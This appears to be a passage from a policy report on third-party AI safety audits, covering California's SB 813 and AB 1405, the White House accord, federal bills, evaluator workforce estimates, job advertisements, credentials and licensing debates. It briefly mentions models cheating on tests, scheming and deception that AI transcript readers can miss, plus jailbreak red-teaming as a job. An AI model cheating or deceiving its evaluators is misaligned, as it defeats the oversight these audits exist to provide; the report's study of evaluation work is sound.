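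### California's two laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. Accounts of SB 813 differ because legislators rewrote it late. In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) analysed a version that would have created a seven-member standards commission. The commission would have written a minimum standard for compliance with state law and an advanced standard for safety that went well beyond it.

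Under the enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency, rather than a commission, will designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish application requirements and criteria, so the first designations may not come until that year. The agency must consider an applicant's technical staff, its methods and its independence from the companies it assesses. A designated organisation can charge market rates as long as its fee doesn't depend on the result.

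Under the law, no developer has to hire one of these organisations. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the framework voluntary and says it carries out one of the main recommendations of the governor's expert panel on AI (*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*).

A provision about lawsuits might still lead developers to pay for an assessment. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit of that system under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Earlier drafts gave developers much more protection. One made certification a defence to liability, and a later one had courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Those drafts would have created far more demand for assessments, but would also have given developers a strong incentive to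 choose the most lenient certifier.

From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" in California without joining a state registry, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The term means an audit of the controls and processes that a company needs to comply with state law. A test of whether a model can help make a weapon probably falls outside this definition, unless the tester does it as part of such an audit.

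Several of its rules address gaps that Bak-Coleman found in the evaluators' own standard, AEF-1:

- Individuals can't seek or negotiate a job with the company while they are auditing it.
- An auditing firm can't assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
- Auditors can't assess a system or control that they materially helped to design or run.
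- The report must describe what the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in the evidence or access.

In a covered audit, the first rule would forbid job discussions like those between a METR evaluator and Anthropic. But an auditor can still accept a job with the company the day after finishing the audit, because legislators removed an earlier 12-month ban on such moves.

An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration after notice and a chance to correct the violation. Licensed accountants instead satisfy the independence rules by following their own profession's standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

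### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with President Trump. The commitment calls for controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of models (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Each company will have an "independent external auditor" assess whether the controls work. A committee of the company's board will then review reports from the internal and external auditors (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

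Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it. The accord suggests that its steps might later become law. A company could probably satisfy it with anything from a short review by an accountancy firm to years of embedded work. The accord may have helped bring about OpenAI's four embedded assessments, though Sam Altman had promised much the same two weeks earlier.

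The government's vetting of hacking models under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary too, and its framework is unpublished.

### Proposals for a federal duty

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants much stricter rules. In a June essay that the Californian committee quotes, he proposed that a qualified third party test every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. He also wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. In November, he added calls for evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

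Anthropic published a more detailed framework with the June essay. Evaluators would receive the unredacted version of a developer's latest risk report and access to its most capable models. They would then publish a review covering, among other things, whether the developer's redactions were appropriate. They could generally publish what they liked, except for confidential information. That would be an improvement, but the exception is broad enough to allow redactions like those Anthropic made to METR's November report.

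In early December, Congress had three main proposals before it, none of which had become law. As introduced in July, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act would have required third-party audits of frontier developers and overridden some state laws on the same subject, according to MLex. The revised version would leave stronger state laws in place, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's December overview of the bills. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before the release of an advanced model, so someone would have to test each model before then. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, which could leave private evaluators with less work and more competition for staff.

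DLA Piper reports that a separate discussion draft, the "Great American AI Act", would have the federal government license the organisations that audit large developers. This proposal comes closest to the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues want.

### Who would do the work

Illinois requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and to have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accountancy firm could qualify by hiring a few specialists as contractors. METR and Apollo Research have the specialists but would have to learn the formal requirements of auditing. The most likely arrangement is a partnership in which an accountancy firm examines the records and signs the report while a specialist evaluator judges the technical claims.

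The rule on financial interests would exclude some pairings of developer and auditor. If Anthropic still owns part of Goodfire, it could not hire Goodfire as its Illinois auditor. OpenAI could still hire Goodfire, because the rule covers only financial interests between a developer and its own auditor, not stakes held by competitors.

The estimate below, used to judge whether there are enough qualified people, assumes ten developers, each releasing three new or substantially changed models a year. Nobody knows exactly how many developers the Illinois law covers, although the state will publish a list of those that file the disclosure statements required from January 2027. The White House accord has six signatories, and adding Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, brings the total to seven.

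METR's November assessment of Anthropic addressed one question and took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks. An Illinois audit covers many more questions, so the estimate for an audit is three times as much work. The estimate for pre-release testing is based on four people spending four weeks on each of Amodei's four risks. Four weeks matches the 20 business days that the EU code describes as appropriate for most evaluations. A working year is counted as 44 weeks per person.

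| Work | Calculation | Person-years needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| Annual audits | 10 developers × 82.5 person-weeks | 19 |
| Pre-release tests | 30 models × 4 risks × 16 person-weeks | 44 |
| Both | | About 62 |

On the supply side, the AI Evaluator Forum has twelve member organisations. If each had ten qualified people who could spend half their time on this work, they would provide 60 person-years. METR has more than ten such people, but some of the others probably have fewer.

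On these assumptions, evaluators could manage the Illinois audits but would fall slightly short if every release also needed outside tests for all four risks. The result is sensitive to the number of releases: with five per developer instead of three, testing alone would take about 73 person-years. Timing is a bigger problem than the annual total. If all ten developers prepared a release in the same month, the tests would need 160 people at once, and the twelve organisations would have only 120 even if they stopped all other work. An expert in biological weapons also can't easily fill in for an expert in scheming.

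CAISI's record provides a rough check on the estimate, which assumes 30 models a year and four risks for each. NIST reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. If it did them all after its first agreements in August 2024, that is about two a month, or 24 a year.

Accountancy firms could take over much of the audit work, since checking whether a company followed its framework partly involves comparing records, but they could do little to relieve the shortage in testing.

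### Arguments for and against mandatory audits

Supporters argue that companies have little reason to volunteer bad news. The Californian committee cites American Airlines, which extended its booking program to other airlines in the 1980s. An audit found that the program always listed American's own flights first, even when they were longer or more expensive, and the airline's president told Congress that it had built the program for that purpose. An AI company may be more conscientious, but outsiders can't confirm this without an evaluation.

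A requirement would also be fairer to careful companies, since being candid puts a developer at less of a disadvantage when its competitors have to publish audits too. This may be one reason OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois law and both Californian ones.

Critics object that an audit is only as good as its criteria. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that Illinois has auditors check companies against the companies' own standards. A developer that promises little can therefore easily comply.

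The framework must cover all ten subjects and be public, so anyone can compare a vague one with a competitor's. That helps, but it doesn't set a minimum. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CIO Dive that safety audits work best when there is a defined set of expectations, and called the Californian laws a small step towards one. They would have been a larger step if legislators had kept the commission, whose job was to write those standards.

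BSA, a trade association for software companies, argues that because standards are lacking, California should build on national and international work instead of creating a separate regime. OpenAI would also prefer a federal requirement but thinks California can help set the rules in the meantime. Waiting also has a drawback, because evaluators can't hire and train people for audits that nobody has to buy. The start dates of 2028 and 2029 seem a reasonable compromise, if the standards are ready by then.

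Another worry is that developers will capture their auditors. None of the enacted laws stops a developer from choosing its auditor, paying it and replacing it the following year. Supporters can point to the signed public report, which puts the auditor's reputation at stake, and to California's registry, which will accept complaints of misconduct. The state could provide a stronger remedy by assigning auditors, or at least by requiring developers to change them every few years.

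Cost is the weakest objection to the Illinois law. Brundage and colleagues estimate that their most basic level of audit would cost the smallest company the law covers about 0.1% of its revenue. California's rules may be harder on small auditors, which will have to pay registration fees and keep their records for ten years, while accountants can rely largely on systems they already have.

The exemption for smaller developers could leave a dangerous model unaudited, because a model's danger doesn't depend on its developer's revenue. A start-up could use investors' money to train a model above Illinois's computing threshold while earning only $100 million a year. It would have to publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents, but it would not need an auditor.

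## Jobs, skills, pay and qualifications

The estimate that audits and tests of ten developers would take about 62 person-years doesn't account for differences in evaluators' skills. An engineer who can run a model through 500 tasks overnight may not know whether its advice on a laboratory procedure would work, and a biologist who does know may never have written test code.

### The main roles

The table describes an ordinary week in each role. In a small organisation, one person often does several of these jobs.

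| Role | A typical week | Main workplaces |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation engineer | Builds tasks and harnesses, runs a new checkpoint through them, repairs broken runs | AI companies, independent evaluators, government institutes |
| Subject expert in biology or cyber security | Writes problems with answers, grades the model's attempts, judges how much they would help a novice | AI companies, independent evaluators, government institutes |
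| Elicitation researcher | Changes the prompts, tools and token budget to see whether a score rises | AI companies, independent evaluators, government institutes |
| Statistician | Sets sample sizes, calculates uncertainty, measures how often filters and graders are wrong | AI companies, independent evaluators, banks |
| Transcript analyst | Reads suspicious runs, separates failures from cheating and refusals, checks the work of AI readers | AI companies, independent evaluators, government institutes |
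| Safeguard tester | Looks for jailbreaks, reports them, attacks the repaired version | AI companies, government institutes, specialist firms |
| Report and policy lead | Drafts findings, negotiates redactions, explains results to managers or officials | AI companies, independent evaluators, government institutes |
| Bank model validator | Tests a model on the bank's own cases and writes a report for the committee that approves it | Banks |
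| AI auditor | Compares records with a written claim, interviews staff, files the evidence | Accountancy firms, certification bodies, specialist auditors |

Employers often use other job titles. OpenAI's nearest equivalent to a statistician is a data scientist. According to *Data Scientist, Preparedness*, this person finds out why a filter blocks harmless requests or misses harmful ones, recommends changes and tracks whether they work. The threat modeler in OpenAI's *Threat Modeler, Preparedness* connects test results to decisions by describing how each kind of harm could happen, checking that the tests cover it, and helping the biology and cyber leads estimate how much risk remains with the safeguards in place.

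Much evaluation work is software engineering. METR wants the group that runs its evaluations to have people who can write software and carry out research, more than people who can come up with research ideas. METR (2026) also advertised for an engineer to manage its cloud services, including Inspect, an open-source tool for running tests. Tests don't last long. METR describes its time-horizon test as close to saturation, the point at which the best models complete nearly everything in it. It expects to run a successor on models over the next 6 to 18 months, so someone hired to run the present test may soon help build another.

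AI companies also hire subject experts for work that only partly overlaps with evaluation. In July, Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) counted 32 openings at Anthropic for people to prevent misuse involving explosives, nuclear weapons, financial scams and other harms, with pay in the mid- to upper-$200,000s. The count includes at least one job outside pre-release evaluation, for an "enforcement analyst" to enforce rules against users.

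### What employers advertise

The advertisements below illustrate the range of posts but do not measure the market. Besides those already mentioned, they include two from OpenAI, *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* and *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), and two from Anthropic, *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026) and *Staff+ Software Engineer, Safeguards Evals*. Two more are general calls for applicants to Britain's AI Security Institute, *Expression of Interest- Chem Bio* and *Expression of Interest- Red Team*. The sample includes no banks or assurance firms, so it does not show what validators and auditors earn.

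| Employer and post | Main requirements or work | Location | Salary | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, agent safety researcher | Research or machine-learning engineering; no safety experience needed | San Francisco | $380,000–$500,000 | Online 3 September 2026 |
| OpenAI, data scientist | Significant experience of data analysis in a high-stakes field; SQL and Python | San Francisco | $347,000–$400,000 | Online 21 June 2026 |
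| OpenAI, threat modeler | Deep experience of threat modelling, risk analysis or adversarial thinking | San Francisco | $325,000 | Online 17 July 2026 |
| OpenAI, cyber risk researcher | Research on frontier cyber risks | San Francisco | $295,000–$445,000 | Posted 19 February 2026 |
| Anthropic, red-team engineer | Penetration testing, jailbreaking, published findings | San Francisco or remote in the US, with travel | $320,000–$405,000 | Online 1 September 2026 |
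| Anthropic, senior evaluation engineer | Software for measuring models and the systems that catch misuse | New York and two other places | $320,000–$485,000 | Undated |
| METR, evaluation execution | Software engineering and carrying out research | Not included | Not included | Undated |
| METR, infrastructure engineer | Cloud services and evaluation software | Berkeley, California | Not included | Posted March 2026 |
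| AI Security Institute, chemistry and biology | Work combining AI and natural science, at several levels of seniority; security clearance | London | £65,000–£145,000 | Undated |
| AI Security Institute, red team | Testing of safeguards, with access to unreleased models | London | £65,000–£145,000 | Undated |

At $1.35 to the pound, the institute's top salary is about $196,000, roughly two-thirds of the lowest salary OpenAI offers in these four posts. OpenAI also offers equity.

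METR's pay has been closer to that of the companies. In April 2025 it offered research engineers $158,000 to $276,000 and senior research engineers $276,000 to $420,000. Those figures are probably out of date. The top of the senior range is comparable to the company salaries in the table, but METR is a non-profit and has no shares to offer.

Some advertised pay ranges are too wide to help applicants much. Anthropic advertises $320,000 to $850,000 for its *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)* role, presumably to cover several levels of seniority. Counting listings can also overstate the number of vacancies. The AI Security Institute had eight listings on its job board on 12 October 2026, but four were expressions of interest rather than specific vacancies.

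Immigration and security rules also limit who can apply. Staff on the institute's chemistry and biology team need Developed Vetting, one of the British government's highest clearances. Applicants must have lived in the UK for at least five of the past ten years, which rules out many foreign experts. Anthropic sponsors visas, and METR says it can probably do so for its infrastructure engineer.

### How red-team and assurance posts differ

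Anthropic wants its red-team engineer to have attacked systems, using tools such as Metasploit, and to have jailbroken models. Candidates should have discovered new kinds of attack and combined several weaknesses into a single attack. They should also have public evidence of this work, such as entries in the standard catalogue of software flaws. In the job, the engineer imitates a sophisticated criminal and carries out attacks from start to finish.

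Anthropic's closest equivalent to an assurance post may be the *Applied Safety Research Engineer, Safeguards*, which has closed. That engineer develops methods to make safety evaluations representative and robust, which largely involves sampling and measurement. Both posts advertised a salary of $320,000 to $405,000, so the advertised pay was no higher for attack than for measurement. Both engineers work for the company whose models they test, so neither can judge those models independently.

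Someone in a full assurance post must be able to set the criteria and the sample in advance, keep records from which an outsider would reach the same conclusion, and turn down work that would compromise the firm's independence. Anyone who signs the report, as the lead auditor must in Illinois, also needs the confidence to refuse to sign when the evidence is insufficient.

Many skills transfer between pre-release evaluation and AI assurance. Both need people who understand how models fail, can write code to test them and can describe a failure so that others can reproduce it. A red-teamer who moves into assurance also knows how hard a determined attacker would try, which an accountant who does the same may not.

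The habits are harder to change. A red-teamer can move on once an attack works, whereas an assurance team has to finish its sample, including hundreds of dull cases in which nothing goes wrong. It may then have to defend a conclusion that favours the company. An auditor who wants to become a red-teamer needs more time, because finding new attacks takes years of practice that audit work doesn't provide.

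### Routes in

Fellowships and residencies give newcomers the most structured way in. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists free or funded programmes, most of which require neither a doctorate nor machine learning publications. Recent additions include a paid Anthropic residency of six weeks to six months for established technical leaders, and M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals. Application windows are short, and many of the coming winter's programmes had closed by October 2026, so registering interest between rounds is worthwhile.

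Security professionals can apply directly for red-team posts, where a record of real findings counts for more than knowledge of AI safety. Some posts, such as OpenAI's agent safety post, are also open to software engineers and quantitative researchers. A less common route is to do some of the work first. In April 2025 METR offered a bounty for trying tasks like its own, and said it might consider people who did especially well for a full-time job.

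Accountants and auditors currently have to teach themselves much of what they need for AI assurance. ICAEW, the accountancy body, quoted one practitioner at an event as saying "There's no university course for this". At the same event, Dan Howl of BCS, Britain's chartered institute for IT, said assurance staff should have, for example, a basic grasp of statistics and Bayesian probability. ICAEW also reported that the British government plans to develop pathways into AI assurance from auditing, cyber security, data science and software development.

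Bank model validators may be the best prepared for assurance work. They are used to challenging colleagues who want to launch something and to documenting why a model isn't good enough. They would need to learn elicitation and agent testing, but because they already work with samples and error rates, they could probably learn these skills faster than an engineer could learn to assess models independently.

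### Credentials

Three credentials come up most often, and they examine different things:

| Credential | What it examines | Whom it suits |
|---|---|---|
| AIGP, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP | Laws, frameworks and ways of governing AI in an organisation | Policy, compliance and governance staff |
| Advanced in AI Audit, from the IT audit association ISACA | AI governance and risk, how AI systems operate, and audit techniques | People who already hold an audit qualification |
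| ISO/IEC 42001 lead auditor, from various training bodies | Planning and leading an audit of an AI management system | Certification auditors and consultants |

None of the three qualifications mainly tests whether someone can find a fault in a working model. OpenAI does not ask for any of them in its advertisements for an agent safety researcher, a data scientist and a threat modeler, and neither does Anthropic in its advertisement for a red-team engineer. Certification bodies and accountancy firms probably value them more, because they have to show clients and accreditors that their auditors are competent.

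In *Going pro?*, a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people who work in or know about AI assurance. Nearly all thought some form of certification or accreditation would help. But one said that many people "in the trenches" already had the expertise and didn't need another certificate. Groves and colleagues point out that a credential experts ignore could mark its holders as beginners.

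The lead auditor's credential is also limited by the quality of the standard behind it. An interviewee with an auditing background complained that a company could meet some criteria in ISO/IEC 42001 "by doing the littlest amount or by doing an enormous amount". A well-trained auditor would notice the difference, but those criteria would provide no grounds for failing the company that did less.

People entering the field now should decide which job they want before deciding whether to get a credential. An accountant who wants to audit AI controls has a reason to take ISACA's exam, but someone who wants to evaluate frontier models would do better to spend the time building and publishing a test.

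### Britain's attempt to form a profession

In June 2026 the British government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium to prepare for AI assurance to become a recognised profession. BCS leads it. The other core members are the accreditation body UKAS, the standards body BSI, the National Physical Laboratory, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Chartered Quality Institute and two independent experts. techUK leads an advisory group for industry.

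In its first year, the consortium is due to produce:

- a framework of the skills and competencies that assurance work requires;
- a voluntary code of ethics, and a process for registering people who adopt it;
- requirements on the information that assurance providers need from their clients;
- recommendations on data standards and on recognition of British qualifications abroad;
- recommendations on how the profession should grow, including whether to certify people or only register them.

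A certification scheme may follow. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) says the scheme is likely to start with AI auditing, because auditing is the most mature part of the market.

Nobody can yet qualify under the scheme. The code and the skills framework were still in preparation in September 2026, when techUK planned to test the framework against practitioners' experience. The profession still had no agreed list of competencies and no professional body to uphold standards. On 30 November, *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (Buckley, 2026) described the consortium's work on the profession as continuing and asked government to support "flexible certification pathways".

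None of the consortium's core members specialises in testing frontier models, so the framework will probably suit an auditor of ordinary business systems better than someone who tests a model for bioweapons risk. Several members also have an interest in the outcome, since BCS registers professionals and BSI sells certification. Many of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed likewise thought their own organisation was best placed to do the certifying. The consortium can reduce these conflicts of interest by publishing the reasons for its decisions and letting other bodies award the qualifications.

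Interviewees in *Going pro?* agreed that assurance needs technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of risk management, but disagreed about how much of each. Few people have all three, so Groves and colleagues favour teams of specialists who can explain their work to one another, and certification in separate tracks. A lawyer and a biologist could then each qualify without learning the other's job. They also suggest different expectations for beginners and experienced staff.

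### Licensing now, or after methods settle

Licensing would go further than certification, which shows that someone has passed a test, by making it illegal to practise without a licence. One argument for licensing is that almost anyone can now call themselves an AI auditor, and no one can bar them from practising. Emma Logan, deputy president of BCS, has called for the AI industry to professionalise so that the public can be confident that the technology is safe (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*).

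The public seems to support registration. In a YouGov survey of more than 2,000 British adults, reported by the Engineering Council, 82% said that IT professionals in high-impact AI roles should be registered and held to independent standards. The survey appeared in a BCS report that recommended registration, and it asked about people who work on AI in general, not those who assess it. Another British survey, cited by Groves and colleagues, found that 53% of respondents wrongly believed AI tools already had to be certified before they reached the market, which means many people may be relying on checks that don't exist.

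The main objection to licensing assessors is that nobody has settled what they should know. One interviewee told Groves and colleagues that the methods for evaluating agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. An exam written in 2025 around METR's time-horizon test would already need rewriting. The British government is not yet accrediting firms because it considers the market too young, and the same reason applies to a technical exam for individuals.

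A premature licence would also shut out capable people while evaluators are scarce, and it might make its holders overconfident. Groves and colleagues worry that someone with a general certificate could approve a system for hospitals or banks without knowing the dangers specific to medicine or finance.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Rules of conduct, such as declaring conflicts of interest, keeping records and stating what the assessor could not examine, do not become outdated when a new model appears. Britain could register assessors under such rules now and remove those who break them, much as California plans to do with its registry. A voluntary code with no way to remove people would be much weaker. Technical qualifications can stay optional for longer, offered in separate subjects and with short expiry dates.

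A practical way to tell when a technical licence would be worth having is to give several qualified teams the same model, claim and access, and see whether they reach the same conclusion. If they usually do, an exam can test for the skill they share. Otherwise, a buyer would learn little from a licence about whether to trust the holder's judgement.

### Which tasks AI agents take over

AI agents already do much of the repetitive work, such as writing test code, running models through tasks, generating variations on attacks and making the first pass through transcripts. Employers are hiring people to automate more of it. Anthropic wants its red-team engineer to build automated tests that run continuously, and in a 2025 advertisement for a cyber evaluation role it asked for help with automated analysis of cyber harm across all its products.

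Automation changes what evaluators do more than it removes the need for them. If an agent can run 10,000 tests overnight, someone still has to decide which tests are worth running and whether the results support the claim. Someone also has to check the AI models that read the test output, because they can miss deception. Using a reader from the same developer as the model being tested adds a further risk, since the two may share blind spots.

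Other tasks are likely to stay with people for longer because they depend on trust or responsibility. A worried employee may confide in an evaluator, but perhaps not in software that records everything. A company's board can question the person who signed a report, and a regulator can bar that person from signing another, but these measures would do little to hold a model accountable.

Grading answers and reading ordinary transcripts is dull work, but it teaches beginners what a real failure looks like. If agents do nearly all of it, employers will have fewer junior posts to offer and may later struggle to replace the experts who check the agents. Trainees could read a random sample of transcripts before they see the AI's assessment. This would take some time, but it would also measure how often the AI is wrong.
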